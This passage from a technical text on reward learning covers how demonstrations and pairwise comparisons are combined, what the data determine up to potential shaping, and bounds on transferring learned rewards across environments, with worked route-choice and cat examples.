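for each prompt x and response y. The term λ(x) is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison. The analyst can therefore write the comparison loss in terms of the policy and skip the separate reward, which is the idea behind direct preference optimisation. Mohri and Zhong prove that this gives the same policy as fitting a reward and then optimising it.

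The theorem assumes that people prefer one response to another with probability exp(−Φ(z)), where Φ is the loss. The probabilities of the two possible answers must sum to one, as they do for the logistic loss. For the hinge and squared losses, they sum to 0.74 when the rewards are equal, so the theorem doesn't justify those losses as models of people. It does cover Thurstone's model, which uses the normal distribution in place of σ and also has a convex loss.

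### When people compare more carefully than they act

The traveller's comparisons and demonstrations gave the same weights because both had the same amount of noise. But her demonstrations might be noisier if she chooses routes in a hurry and compares them at leisure. To allow for this, we can divide the return gap by a noise level τ_c for comparisons. The probability that she prefers ζ to ζ′ is then σ((R(ζ) − R(ζ′))/τ_c), so halving τ_c squares the odds that she prefers ζ.

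| | τ_c = 1 | τ_c = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers route 1 to route 2 | 67% | 80% |
| Prefers route 1 to route 3 | 86% | 97% |
| Prefers route 2 to route 3 | 75% | 90% |
| Fitted w₁, assuming τ_c = 1 | 1.79 | 3.58 |
| Fitted w₂, assuming τ_c = 1 | 1.10 | 2.20 |

An analyst who assumes τ_c = 1 in both cases gets weights that are twice as large in the second. The ranking of the routes and the ratio between the weights stay the same, so an agent that always takes the best route behaves the same way. But a softmax policy with τ = 1 would take the routes on 78%, 20% and 2% of days, instead of 60%, 30% and 10%.

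Comparisons determine only the ratio of the reward to the noise level τ_c, just as demonstrations determine only its ratio to τ. Knox and colleagues therefore ignore the noise level in most of their work. They point out that it matters when the loss has another term, because the scale of the reward then affects both terms. A loss for demonstrations is such a term. If the traveller's comparisons have half the noise of her demonstrations, the comparisons favour w₁ = 3.58 and the demonstrations favour w₁ = 1.79, although she wants the same thing in both cases.

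## Using demonstrations and comparisons together

If demonstrations and comparisons come from the same unknown reward, the analyst can fit one reward to both. A demonstration shows which option a person thinks is best. Comparisons add information because they can rank options the person would never choose and rule out rewards that treat every option alike.

### Ranking the routes she never takes

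Suppose the traveller always takes route 1, and the rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃ of the three routes lie between −1 and 1. If she chooses optimally, then r₁ ≥ r₂ and r₁ ≥ r₃. These inequalities leave a third of the cube of possible rewards, including every constant reward, which gives all three routes the same value.

She then says that route 2 is better than route 3 by at least 0.5, so r₂ ≥ r₃ + 0.5. A constant reward gives the two routes the same value, so her judgement excludes all constant rewards. The remaining rewards fill only 7% of the cube, but they still differ greatly.

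| Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Lead of route 1 over route 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 1.5 |

If route 1 closed, an agent with any of these rewards would take route 2, which it could not have learned from the demonstrations alone. But if both routes have a reward of 1, the agent may take route 2 even while route 1 is open. To find out whether she values the two routes equally, the analyst has to ask her to compare them.

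Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, give demonstrations and comparisons the same roles in teaching robots. A demonstration gives a rough idea of the whole reward. Asking a person to compare two trajectories yields at most one bit of information, but the robot can choose the question to address a specific uncertainty. They prove that a robot learns most if it collects the demonstrations before it asks questions.

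Targeted questions are especially useful when features vary together. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that such correlations complicate learning in a simulated route-choice task based on Shanghai's roads. If the fastest route is nearly always the cheapest, trips can't show whether time or money matters more to a traveler, but asking them to choose between a fast, expensive route and a slow, cheap one can.

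Combining demonstrations and comparisons assumes that people want the same thing when they act and when they judge. Bıyık and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. No single reward explains both how they drive and how they want the car to drive, so the analyst should fit a reward to each kind of data separately and compare the results before combining the data.

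### Why the combined problem is convex

Let L_D(r) be the suboptimality loss for the demonstrations and L_C(r) the logistic loss for the comparisons. The combined loss is

L(r) = w_D L_D(r) + w_C L_C(r), with weights w_D, w_C ≥ 0.

The demonstration loss and the comparison loss are both convex in the reward, so their weighted sum is too. If the demonstrations and the comparisons each restrict the reward to a convex set, the rewards that satisfy both sets of constraints also form a convex set.

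The combined loss is flat only along directions in which the demonstration loss and the comparison loss are both flat. Comparisons therefore remove an ambiguity left by the demonstrations only if the comparison loss changes along that direction. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all three routes changes neither loss, so this ambiguity remains.

### A linear program for recorded data

In their 2024 paper, Kim and colleagues combine constraints instead of losses. The analyst has N recordings of H steps each and a set of comparisons, and can't run new experiments or look up the transition probabilities. The method has six steps:

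1. Estimate the demonstrator's occupancy measure μ̂_E(s,a) by discounted counting, as before. Count transitions the same way to get μ̂_E(s,a,s′), the share of time in which action a in state s leads to s′.
2. Write down the constraints on the value function v. The dual program requires v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′), which contains the unknown P. Multiplying by μ_E(s,a) and substituting the counts gives

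   μ̂_E(s,a) v(s) − γ Σ_s′ μ̂_E(s,a,s′) v(s′) ≥ μ̂_E(s,a) r(s,a).

3. Limit the duality gap, which is the upper bound from v minus the demonstrator's return:

   (1−γ) Σ_s ν₀(s) v(s) + ε_x max_s |v(s)| − ⟨r, μ̂_E⟩ ≤ ε_g.

4. Require every reward to lie between −1 and 1.
5. For each comparison, require the return of the rejected trajectory minus the return of the preferred one to be at most ε_r.
6. Among the rewards that remain, choose the one that maximises ⟨r, μ̂_E − μ̂_sub⟩, where μ̂_sub comes from recordings of a poor policy, such as one that acts at random.

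The formula in step 3 is for the version used in the experiments. The term with ε_x allows for counting errors, which would otherwise make the flow equations impossible to satisfy. The analyst can keep the formula linear by replacing the maximum with a new variable that is at least v(s) and −v(s) for every state. The tolerance ε_g allows the demonstrator to be slightly suboptimal. The program remains feasible when ε_g is zero, since r = 0 always satisfies steps 2 to 4, but a very small value may leave only degenerate rewards.

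The tolerance ε_r allows for conflicting answers. If the traveller prefers route 1 to route 2 on one occasion and route 2 to route 1 on another, the two constraints together keep the rewards of these routes within ε_r of each other, even if she preferred route 1 on a thousand other occasions. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a large ε_r and lowering it until the set becomes trivial or empty. An alternative is to give each comparison its own slack and penalise the total slack, which is the hinge loss from the previous section. The problem is still a linear program, but the thousand answers favouring route 1 now outweigh the one favouring route 2.

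Kim and colleagues also allow evaluators to rate how strongly they prefer a trajectory, using a number y between −1 and 1. The preferred trajectory's reward must exceed the other's by at least c|y|, up to a tolerance of ε_r, where the analyst sets the scale c. The traveller's judgement that route 2 is better by at least 0.5 is a constraint of this type.

If the poor policy chooses a route at random, the objective in her example is (2r₁ − r₂ − r₃)/3. Without her judgement, the solution is (1, −1, −1), which makes routes 2 and 3 equally bad. Adding her judgement changes the solution to (1, −0.5, −1). The difference of 0.5 between routes 2 and 3 comes from her judgement, but the difference of 1.5 between routes 1 and 2 comes from the objective, so it doesn't measure how much she prefers route 1.

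### The two guarantees and the coverage condition

The guarantee for demonstrations is that, with probability at least 1 − 3δ, every reward in the estimated set satisfies

⟨r, μ_E⟩ ≥ ⟨r, μ⟩ − ε for every μ in M with μ(s,a) ≤ B μ_E(s,a) for all s and a,

where, for S states and A actions,

ε = ε_g + (1+B)γ^H + (1−γ^H) [ √((2/N) log(1/δ)) + B √((2SA/N) log(2/δ)) ].

The condition with B, called the coverage condition, limits the guarantee to comparisons between the demonstrator and policies that spend at most B times as long as she does on each state-action pair. A larger B covers more policies but weakens the bound. A large enough B covers every policy only if the demonstrator sometimes takes every action in every state she could reach. Kim and colleagues make the claim without this requirement.

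Otherwise, the constraints can allow bad rewards. For the traveller who always takes route 1, the counts for routes 2 and 3 are zero, so the constraints in step 2 become 0 ≥ 0 for those routes. Ignoring sampling error, steps 2 to 4 then allow the reward (−1, 0, 0), under which she takes the worst route every day. The inequalities r₁ ≥ r₂ and r₁ ≥ r₃ in the example came from knowledge of the routes, which recordings of route 1 don't provide. The objective in step 6 still selects a sensible reward here, but the guarantee doesn't cover this choice.

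The formula for ε is also very conservative. With B = 100, γ = 0.95 and H = 20, the term (1+B)γ^H is 36, although the returns of two policies can't differ by more than 2. Each recording would need to be 180 steps long to bring this term below 0.01. Even then, a problem with ten states and two actions would need about 120 million recordings to bring the last term down to 0.1 for δ = 0.1.

The guarantee for comparisons concerns new pairs drawn in the same way as the old ones. With n comparisons and probability at least 1 − δ, the chance that the reward violates the constraint for a new pair is at most

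√(log(1/δ) / (2n)).

This is 3.9% for 1,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05. The bound holds for any model in which evaluators become more likely to prefer a trajectory as its advantage in return grows. But the proof treats r as fixed before the analyst sees the comparisons. If the analyst picks r to fit them, a valid bound must also depend on the number of unknown rewards. A textbook bound for that case gives about 35% with 20 unknown rewards. The guarantee also doesn't exclude r = 0, which satisfies every constraint when no margin is required.

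### The experiment

Kim and colleagues tested the program on random problems with ten states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.95. One action earned 1.0 in every state and the other earned 0.9. Each recording had 20 steps, and they ran 200 trials for each sample size. They scored a fitted reward by finding its best policy and adding up the absolute differences between that policy's occupancy measure and that of the truly optimal policy. The score is 0 if the two measures are identical and 2 if they don't overlap.

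With demonstrations alone, the linear program generally had a smaller error than a maximum-likelihood method. The demonstrator took the better action only 52% of the time, not much better than random. This made the task hard, but it also meant that the demonstrations covered both actions well, whereas a flawless demonstrator would never have taken the worse one.

Adding comparisons reduced the error further, and ratings of preference strength reduced it more than simple choices did. The extra improvement from ratings may come partly from more reliable data, because the simulated ratings always favoured the better trajectory, while the simulated choices followed the Bradley–Terry model and were sometimes wrong.

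With comparisons alone, the linear program's error fell quickly as the data grew, while that of pessimistic maximum likelihood fell slowly. In these runs, the simulated evaluators always chose the better trajectory. This contradicts the Bradley–Terry model, on which pessimistic maximum likelihood relies and under which evaluators often choose the worse of two similar trajectories. Perfect choices also suit the linear program, which required each preferred trajectory to score at least 0.01 higher than the other and might have had no solution if some choices had been wrong.

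An example in the same paper shows how maximum likelihood can fail. An evaluator always prefers option 3 to option 2 and option 2 to option 1. The analyst asks about options 1 and 2 more than about 40 times as often as about options 2 and 3, and never about options 1 and 3. Maximum likelihood with a limit on the size of the rewards then ranks option 2 first, because it uses most of the permitted range to separate options 1 and 2. The pessimistic version makes the same mistake. The linear program needs only one comparison of options 2 and 3 to get the order right. But if the evaluator is as noisy as the traveller, who prefers route 2 to route 1 a third of the time, a single answer is weak evidence and the linear program gives it too much weight.

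### Joint likelihood

The alternative is to model the noise in both kinds of data and add the log-likelihoods. Kim and colleagues called this combination unexplored for likelihood methods, although Bıyık and colleagues had already used demonstrations and comparisons to update a probability distribution over reward weights. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) extends the idea to six types of feedback, including ratings and corrections, by treating each as a noisy choice from a set of options. The constraint approach is closely related. When the noise in demonstrations goes to zero, each demonstration becomes a constraint that its trajectory is at least as good as every alternative (*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, 2026).

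For demonstrations, there are usually too many possible trajectories to sum over. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) replaces the full set with a small one containing the demonstration and trajectories that the learning agent has recently produced. The log-likelihood is still concave in r, and computing it requires no planning. The method can also use failed demonstrations, by assuming they are worse than the agent's own trajectories.

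On four simulated tasks, this method clearly outperformed the usual approach of fitting a reward to demonstrations and then adjusting it with comparisons. Brown and colleagues also varied the mix of feedback while keeping the total amount roughly constant. Successful demonstrations alone worked best on two tasks, demonstrations with comparisons on one, and a mixture that included failed demonstrations on the fourth. So combining the data often helps, but replacing demonstrations with comparisons can make the result worse. All the feedback was simulated, and the comparisons followed the model the method assumes.

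In *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) keep the full demonstration likelihood. They alternate between improving the policy for the current reward and changing the reward so that demonstrations score higher than the policy's own trajectories and preferred trajectories score higher than rejected ones. With neural networks, the objective isn't concave, and their theorem guarantees only that its gradient approaches zero.

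They contrast the joint fit with a two-stage method that fits a policy to the demonstrations, fits a reward to the comparisons, and then trains the policy on that reward with a penalty for moving away from the first policy. For a single choice, the final policy is the softmax of the sum of two rewards, one estimated from each kind of data. The traveller's demonstrations and comparisons each gave rewards of (1.79, 1.10, 0), so the sum is (3.58, 2.20, 0). The two-stage policy therefore takes the routes on 78%, 20% and 2% of days, while the joint fit reproduces her 60%, 30% and 10%.

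Adding the rewards also gives a small, unreliable data set too much influence. Suppose only routes 1 and 2 are open, and the analyst has 1,000 trips, 667 on route 1, and four comparisons. By chance, she prefers route 2 in three of the comparisons, which happens 10% of the time. The two-stage policy then takes route 1 on only 40% of days. The joint fit pools the counts and takes it on 668/1,004, or 67%, of days.

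*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, October 2026) presents the joint method as a general framework with an adjustable weight on each log-likelihood. Setting the weight on demonstrations to zero gives ordinary RLHF. The paper's practical algorithm treats each demonstration as the winner of a comparison with a response the model generated, and uses the logistic loss for both kinds of data.

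RewardBench measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. A reward fitted to both demonstrations and comparisons was right 72.6% of the time on average, compared with 71.2% for one fitted to comparisons alone. Nearly all of this gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%. Accuracy on difficult chat questions fell slightly, from 56.6% to 55.4%. Language models produced both the demonstrations and the preference labels, so the test doesn't show how well the method handles the errors people make.

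### Setting the weights and noise levels

If the noise models are correct and the observations are independent, each observation should count once, so the analyst adds the log-likelihoods. If the two losses are averages instead of sums, the ratio w_D/w_C should equal the number of demonstrations divided by the number of comparisons. Li and colleagues likewise describe their weight as reflecting the relative sizes of the data sets. A lower weight makes sense for data that repeat the same information, such as many answers from one person about one pair.

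Changing the weight w_C can't correct a wrong noise level τ_c, because doubling w_C has the same effect as receiving every answer twice, whereas halving τ_c changes what each answer implies about the reward.

The traveller whose comparisons are half as noisy as her demonstrations illustrates the difference. Her true weights are 1.79 for time and 1.10 for money, in units where τ = 1. Suppose the analyst has 100 trips, assumes τ_c = 1 when it is actually ½, and counts each observation once. The table gives the fitted weights when the observed frequencies equal her true probabilities.

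| Comparisons | w₁ | w₂ | w₂ relative to w₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.89 | 1.18 | 63% |
| 100 | 2.41 | 1.59 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 2.07 | 64% |

With the correct τ_c, every row would be (1.79, 1.10), a ratio of 61%. If the noise level is wrong, either kind of data alone still gives this ratio, but the joint fit doesn't, because it has to fit two incompatible scales at once. Adding comparisons only moves the answer towards the scale set by the comparisons.

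Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, recommend measuring the noise separately for each type of feedback. They give people a known reward, ask for demonstrations or comparisons based on it, and find the noise level that makes the responses most likely. In simulated grid worlds, five responses for each of four known rewards worked about as well as knowing the true noise level. Comparisons were also more informative than demonstrations when people made many mistakes, even with the same noise level for both, so starting with demonstrations is not always the best use of people's time.

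If the noise level is uncertain, Ghosal and colleagues advise assuming too much noise rather than too little, because assuming too little makes a person's mistakes count as strong evidence against the true reward. But their advice is based on one type of feedback at a time, and in a joint fit, errors in either direction distort the reward. For example, if τ_c were really 1 and the analyst assumed ½, 100 trips and 100 comparisons would give weights of 1.16 and 0.66.

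The analyst can also estimate τ_c from the combined data. The comparison loss depends on r/τ_c, so it isn't jointly convex in the reward r and the noise level τ_c. But it is convex in r for any fixed τ_c, so the analyst can try a range of values for τ_c, solve a convex problem for each, and keep the value with the highest total likelihood. In the traveller's case, this would find τ_c = ½. This method assumes she wants the same thing in both settings, since a real difference in what she wants could look like a difference in noise.

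A single noise level may still be too simple, because people can be careful about one feature and ignore another. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) fits one reward to two sets of demonstrations but gives each set its own noise level for every feature. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) does the same for individual comparisons. A feature's rationality coefficient is the inverse of its noise level, and setting it to zero removes the feature from the model of the answer. If the traveller considers only time when she is in a hurry, the analyst can remove money from the model of her trips and let her comparisons determine w₂. Setting these coefficients in advance keeps the problem convex, but fitting them together with the reward does not.

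## Checking what the data determine and whether the reward transfers

Convexity lets the analyst confirm that a reward has the lowest possible loss. It doesn't show which other rewards fit the data equally well, or how an agent trained on this reward would behave if the roads or the rules changed, so an analyst who wants to reuse the reward has to check both.

### Potential shaping

Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, its *potential*, and change the reward to

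r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) Φ(s′).

This change is *potential shaping*. At each step, the agent receives the potential of its current state and pays the discounted potential of the next one. One step later it gets that payment back, so over a whole trajectory only the potential of the starting state remains. To see the effect on policies, multiply the added terms by μ(s,a), sum them and apply the flow constraints:

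⟨r′, μ⟩ = ⟨r, μ⟩ + (1−γ) Σ_s ν₀(s) Φ(s).

The last term doesn't depend on μ, so it adds the same amount to every policy's return and leaves their ranking unchanged. This also holds for regularised returns, because the regulariser doesn't depend on the reward. Adding a constant c to every reward is the special case Φ(s) = c/(1−γ).

Suppose a cat gets a reward of 0.5 for each step it stays in the kitchen and 0 otherwise. Let γ = 0.9, and let the potential be 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall.

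| Action | True reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the kitchen | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Leave the kitchen | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Enter the kitchen | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The immediate reward for leaving the kitchen is now higher than for eating, but coming back carries a penalty of 0.9. The best plan from the kitchen is still to stay and eat, and its discounted return is now 6 instead of 5.

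Suppose the kitchen door jams, so that a cat trying to leave stays where it is. The shaped reward gives 1 for every attempt, so an agent trained on this reward pushes at the door forever instead of eating.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao et al., 2021) cites a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment if the added term uses the state the agent actually reaches. A reward r(s,a) does not depend on that state, so its shaping term contains the old transition probabilities, which are wrong once the door jams.

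### What demonstrations determine

With Shannon entropy, the demonstrator's policy satisfies τ log π_E(a|s) = q(s,a) − v(s). Replacing q(s,a) with the reward plus the discounted value of the next state gives

r(s,a) = τ log π_E(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′).

Cao and colleagues prove that for every choice of v, exactly one reward makes π_E optimal with v as its value function. The feasible rewards are therefore the closed-form reward τ log π_E(a|s) plus any shaping term. For example, a problem with ten states and four actions per state has 40 reward values. The demonstrator's policy determines 30 degrees of freedom, and shaping leaves the other 10 undetermined.

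Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues reached the same conclusion for maximum-entropy IRL in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) extended it to every steep regulariser, and their 2026 paper covers infinite sets of states and actions. The 2023 result assumes that the analyst knows the regulariser and the demonstrator's full policy. If the regulariser is not steep, the analyst learns only an upper limit on the rewards of actions that the demonstrator never takes.

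Rules that limit behaviour cause a similar problem. The 2023 paper adds a safety rule to the earlier example of two actions with rewards of 0 and 2, allowing the second action at most 75% of the time. The demonstrator, who would otherwise take that action 88% of the time, takes it exactly 75% of the time. An analyst who doesn't know about the rule infers a gap of log 3, or 1.10, between the rewards, while one who does know can conclude only that the gap is at least 1.10.

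The analyst can also remove the ambiguity by restricting the reward class. Write the shaping term as (E − γP)Φ, where the matrix E copies each state's potential to all its actions and P averages the potential over the next states. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, with the features as columns of a matrix F, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the data determine it exactly when

rank [F, E − γP] = rank F + rank (E − γP).

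This means that no combination of features equals a shaping term. A common restriction is to let the reward depend only on the state, but that doesn't help if actions don't affect the next state, because every shaping term then also depends only on the state.

### What comparisons determine

If the analyst has unlimited comparisons of whole trajectories and knows the evaluator's noise level, the Bradley–Terry model gives the difference in return between any two trajectories. Skalse and colleagues show that, for rewards that may also depend on the next state, the only changes to the reward that preserve all these differences are shaping with a potential that is equal in all starting states, and arbitrary changes to the rewards of transitions that can't occur.

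Comparisons can therefore rule out rewards that demonstrations can't. The cat's shaped reward adds 1 to every trajectory that starts in the kitchen and nothing to those that start in the hall, so comparing trajectories from different rooms distinguishes it from the true reward. Very short clips work even better. The true rewards for one step of eating and one step of leaving are 0.5 and 0, while the shaped rewards are 0.6 and 1, which reverses the preference. Comparisons of single steps determine the reward up to a constant, provided people judge a clip by its summed reward instead of by regret.

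As before, the data determine the reward only relative to the noise level τ. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) therefore expresses the new agent's τ relative to the demonstrator's. If τ is unknown, the reward's scale is also undetermined, up to a positive factor. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that shaping and positive scaling together correspond exactly to multiplying trajectory returns by a positive number and adding a constant.

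### Two demonstrators in different environments

An analyst with one demonstrator must pick one reward from the feasible set to use in a new environment. Hao and colleagues do this by fixing the average reward in each state under a chosen *anchor policy*. For instance, the analyst might set the reward for a "do nothing" action to zero in every state. The choice makes no difference in the old environment but can change the best policy in the new one, so it should be based on knowledge of the task. Knowing that moving between rooms earns nothing in itself would be enough to recover the cat's true reward.

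A second demonstrator with the same reward can supply this information if her environment differs. Each demonstrator's data determine the reward only up to the shaping terms of her own environment, so together they leave only the terms common to both environments undetermined. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes when this fails. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second change the reward in the same way, up to a constant, the data can't distinguish the changed reward from the original.

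Suppose a second cat lives in a house where the kitchen door sticks half the time. The same change in reward can be shaping in both houses only if the kitchen and hall have equal potentials, so the reward can change only by a constant. A less patient second cat in the first house, with γ = 0.5, would have the same effect. Cao and colleagues show more generally that different discount factors or transition probabilities can determine the reward up to a constant.

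For transition matrices P₁ and P₂ and S states, the condition is

rank [E − γP₁, E − γP₂] = 2S − 1.

Each block has rank S, so the combined matrix would have rank 2S if the two sets of shaping terms had nothing in common. They always share the constants, which lowers the rank to 2S − 1. If the rank is lower still, they share other terms too, and the reward remains ambiguous by more than a constant.

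Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove that knowing the reward up to a constant is also necessary for exact transfer to all nearby environments under any safety limits, so one demonstrator is not enough if the reward is unrestricted.

### A reward with the wrong sign

The rank condition assumes perfect knowledge of both policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show how badly it can mislead an analyst who has only recordings. Their counterexample is the two-state problem from earlier, in which −r fits almost as well as the true reward r. The problem has two actions, γ = 0.9 and Shannon entropy with τ = 1, and r is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0.

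The first demonstrator reaches state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever she does, so we can't tell from her behaviour whether her reward is r or −r. In the second environment, the probability is 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises it to 0.25 + β. The second demonstrator takes that action slightly less than half the time if her reward is r, and slightly more than half the time if it is −r.

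With β = 0.1, the two frequencies are 47.6% and 52.4%. The rank condition holds for every β above zero, so knowing the policies exactly would determine the sign. But an analyst would need to see about 1,800 choices in state 0 before the frequency differed from 50% by two standard errors. With β = 0.01, the number is about 200,000.

Now put an agent trained on −r in a new environment. In state 0, action 0 keeps it there and action 1 takes it to state 1, where it remains forever. An agent with the true reward leaves state 0 with probability 79% at each step, while this one leaves with probability 4%. Starting from state 0, its regularised return under the true reward is 5.9 instead of 15.5. Half of all runs start there, so the average loss is 4.81, or 0.48 after multiplying by 1−γ. (The paper's printed transition law gives a loss of only 1.1 and is probably a misprint, since the environment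 described here reproduces the 4.81.)

### Principal angles and transfer bounds

To compare two rewards in an environment, remove the shaping term that best explains their difference and measure the rest:

dist_P(r, r′) = min over Φ of ‖r − r′ − (E − γP)Φ‖.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the loss from training on r′ when the true reward is r lies between two multiples of the squared distance:

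(σ/2) dist_P(r, r′)² ≤ loss ≤ (1/(2η)) dist_P(r, r′)².

The constant η measures how strongly the regulariser curves, and σ measures how strongly the loss curves as the reward changes. The proof uses the earlier identity between the loss and a Bregman divergence. In the counterexample, the distance between r and −r differs greatly between environments.

| Environment | Distance between r and −r | Loss of an agent trained on −r |
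|---|---|---|
| First demonstrator | 0 | 0 |
| Second demonstrator, β = 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| New environment | 1.51 | 4.81 |

Each reward that fits the first demonstrator is the true reward plus a shaping term for her environment, and together these rewards form a flat sheet. The rewards that fit the second demonstrator form another sheet, and the two cross at the true reward, up to a constant. If they cross at a shallow angle, a small error in the position of either sheet moves the crossing point a long way.

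*Principal angles* extend this idea to many dimensions. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one sheet and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used. The first is always zero, because both sheets contain the constants. The second, θ₂, is positive exactly when the rank condition holds, and the smaller it is, the closer the condition is to failing. To compute the angles, one finds orthonormal bases for the column spaces of E − γP₁ and E − γP₂ and multiplies the transpose of one basis matrix by the other. The singular values of the product are the cosines of the angles.

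If both demonstrators have a loss of at most ε̂ under the learned reward, then an agent trained on it has a loss of at most

ε = ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ₂/2))

in any environment that meets the technical conditions. The table gives the part of this bound that depends on the angle in the counterexample.

| β | θ₂ | 1/sin²(θ₂/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4° | 98,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.8° | 900 |
| 0.75 | 36° | 11 |

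A single demonstrator is enough for approximate transfer to a similar environment. The bound is then

ε = (2/η) max{ 2ε̂/σ, D² sin²(θ_max) },

where D is the largest distance between two rewards in the class and θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old environment and the new one. A large θ₂ between two demonstrators helps the reward transfer anywhere, while a small θ_max helps it transfer to one particular place. Similar transition probabilities guarantee a small θ_max, but they aren't necessary. Changing the first demonstrator's probability of 0.75 to 0.25 leaves the shaping terms exactly the same.

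The constants depend heavily on the regulariser. With Shannon entropy, A actions, rewards of size at most R and an effective horizon H = 1/(1−γ), the ratio of ε to ε̂ contains the factor

A^(2+H) exp(2RH/τ).

For Tsallis entropy with α = ½, the ratio grows only polynomially in the horizon, in proportion to H⁵ A² (2R/τ + 3√A)³. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and R = τ = 1, the Shannon bound is about 700,000 times larger. Under Shannon entropy, very bad actions become exponentially rare, so the recordings contain almost no information about how bad they are. The analyst can't fix this by switching to Tsallis entropy, because the regulariser has to describe the mistakes the demonstrator actually makes.

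Both bounds are too loose for an analyst to use in deciding how many recordings to collect. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour present them as sufficient conditions for the worst case, and leave open whether better constants are possible. The angle is still useful for comparing possible pairs of environments.

### Tests on windy grids and random mazes

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also tested the role of the angle in their grid experiment, where one demonstrator faces a north wind and the other an east wind. The wind pushes the agent one extra square with probability β, which they set to 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. They repeated each combination of β and number of demonstrations 10 times, each time drawing a new true reward that gave +1 or −1 to ten random state-action pairs.

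They then trained agents on the learned rewards in two new environments, one with a full-strength south wind and one with no wind but different controls (for example, "right" moved the agent down). Stronger wind made the angle θ₂ larger. When θ₂ was larger, the learned reward was closer to the true one and worked better in both new environments. When θ₂ was small, the result depended heavily on the starting reward, even though the loss is convex, because the loss was so flat in some directions that 30,000 updates did little to correct a poor starting reward.

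When the analyst can choose the environments in which people give demonstrations, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) provides a method for choosing them. The method uses the Hessian of the loss, which measures the loss's curvature in every direction of the reward weights. Demonstrations in an environment can't determine the weights in directions where the loss has no curvature. After a warm-up that cycles through all the environments, the method picks the one that adds the most curvature in the directions where earlier demonstrations provided little.

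They tested it on sets of ten random environments with 20 states and five actions, using 100 demonstrations in total. The table shows the largest loss across 1,000 unseen environments. In the "even" sets, all pairs of training environments differed by similar amounts. In the "uneven" sets, some pairs were much more alike than others.

| Method | Even set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by curvature, no warm-up | 0.029 | 0.126 |
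| Chosen by curvature, with warm-up | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Each environment in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |
| IRL, one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |

A reward learned in one environment transferred worse than a copy of the demonstrator's policy, although transfer is the usual argument for learning a reward. Learning the reward in several environments reversed this result.

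In a second test with 100 random mazes, choosing mazes by curvature without a warm-up did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking them in turn did after 100. This method often chose unsolvable mazes. When the demonstrator can't reach any goal and wanders at random, her behavior shows that the squares she can reach are all equally good.

Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in every training environment falls in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. In other environments, a bias may remain because some directions of the reward have no curvature in any training environment, and more demonstrations in the training environments can't reduce it. The demonstrators in these tests were all simulated and followed the assumed model exactly.

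### When people don't follow the assumed model

Skalse and Abate study what happens when the demonstrator doesn't follow the assumed model of behaviour. They argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of error. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the exact conditions under which each standard model is robust to such errors. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the model is wrong, with particular attention to behaviour that differs slightly from the model's predictions and to models with a wrong parameter.

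In the two-state counterexample, a small deviation from the model can reverse the sign of the inferred reward. With β = 0.1, a demonstrator who takes action 0 five percentage points more often than the model predicts, perhaps because of a slight preference for the left-hand button, appears to have the reward −r instead of r.

A wrong discount factor can be just as harmful. Suppose a person is equally likely to choose a reward of 1 now or a larger reward ten steps later. If her γ is 0.9, the later reward must be 2.87. An analyst who assumes γ = 0.99 infers that it is 1.11. If both rewards then become available immediately and τ = 1, she takes the larger one 87% of the time, but the analyst predicts 53%.

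The transfer bound of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour still applies when the two demonstrators are imperfect, but it multiplies their misspecification error by the same large constant. Even a small misspecification error may therefore matter if the two environments are similar.

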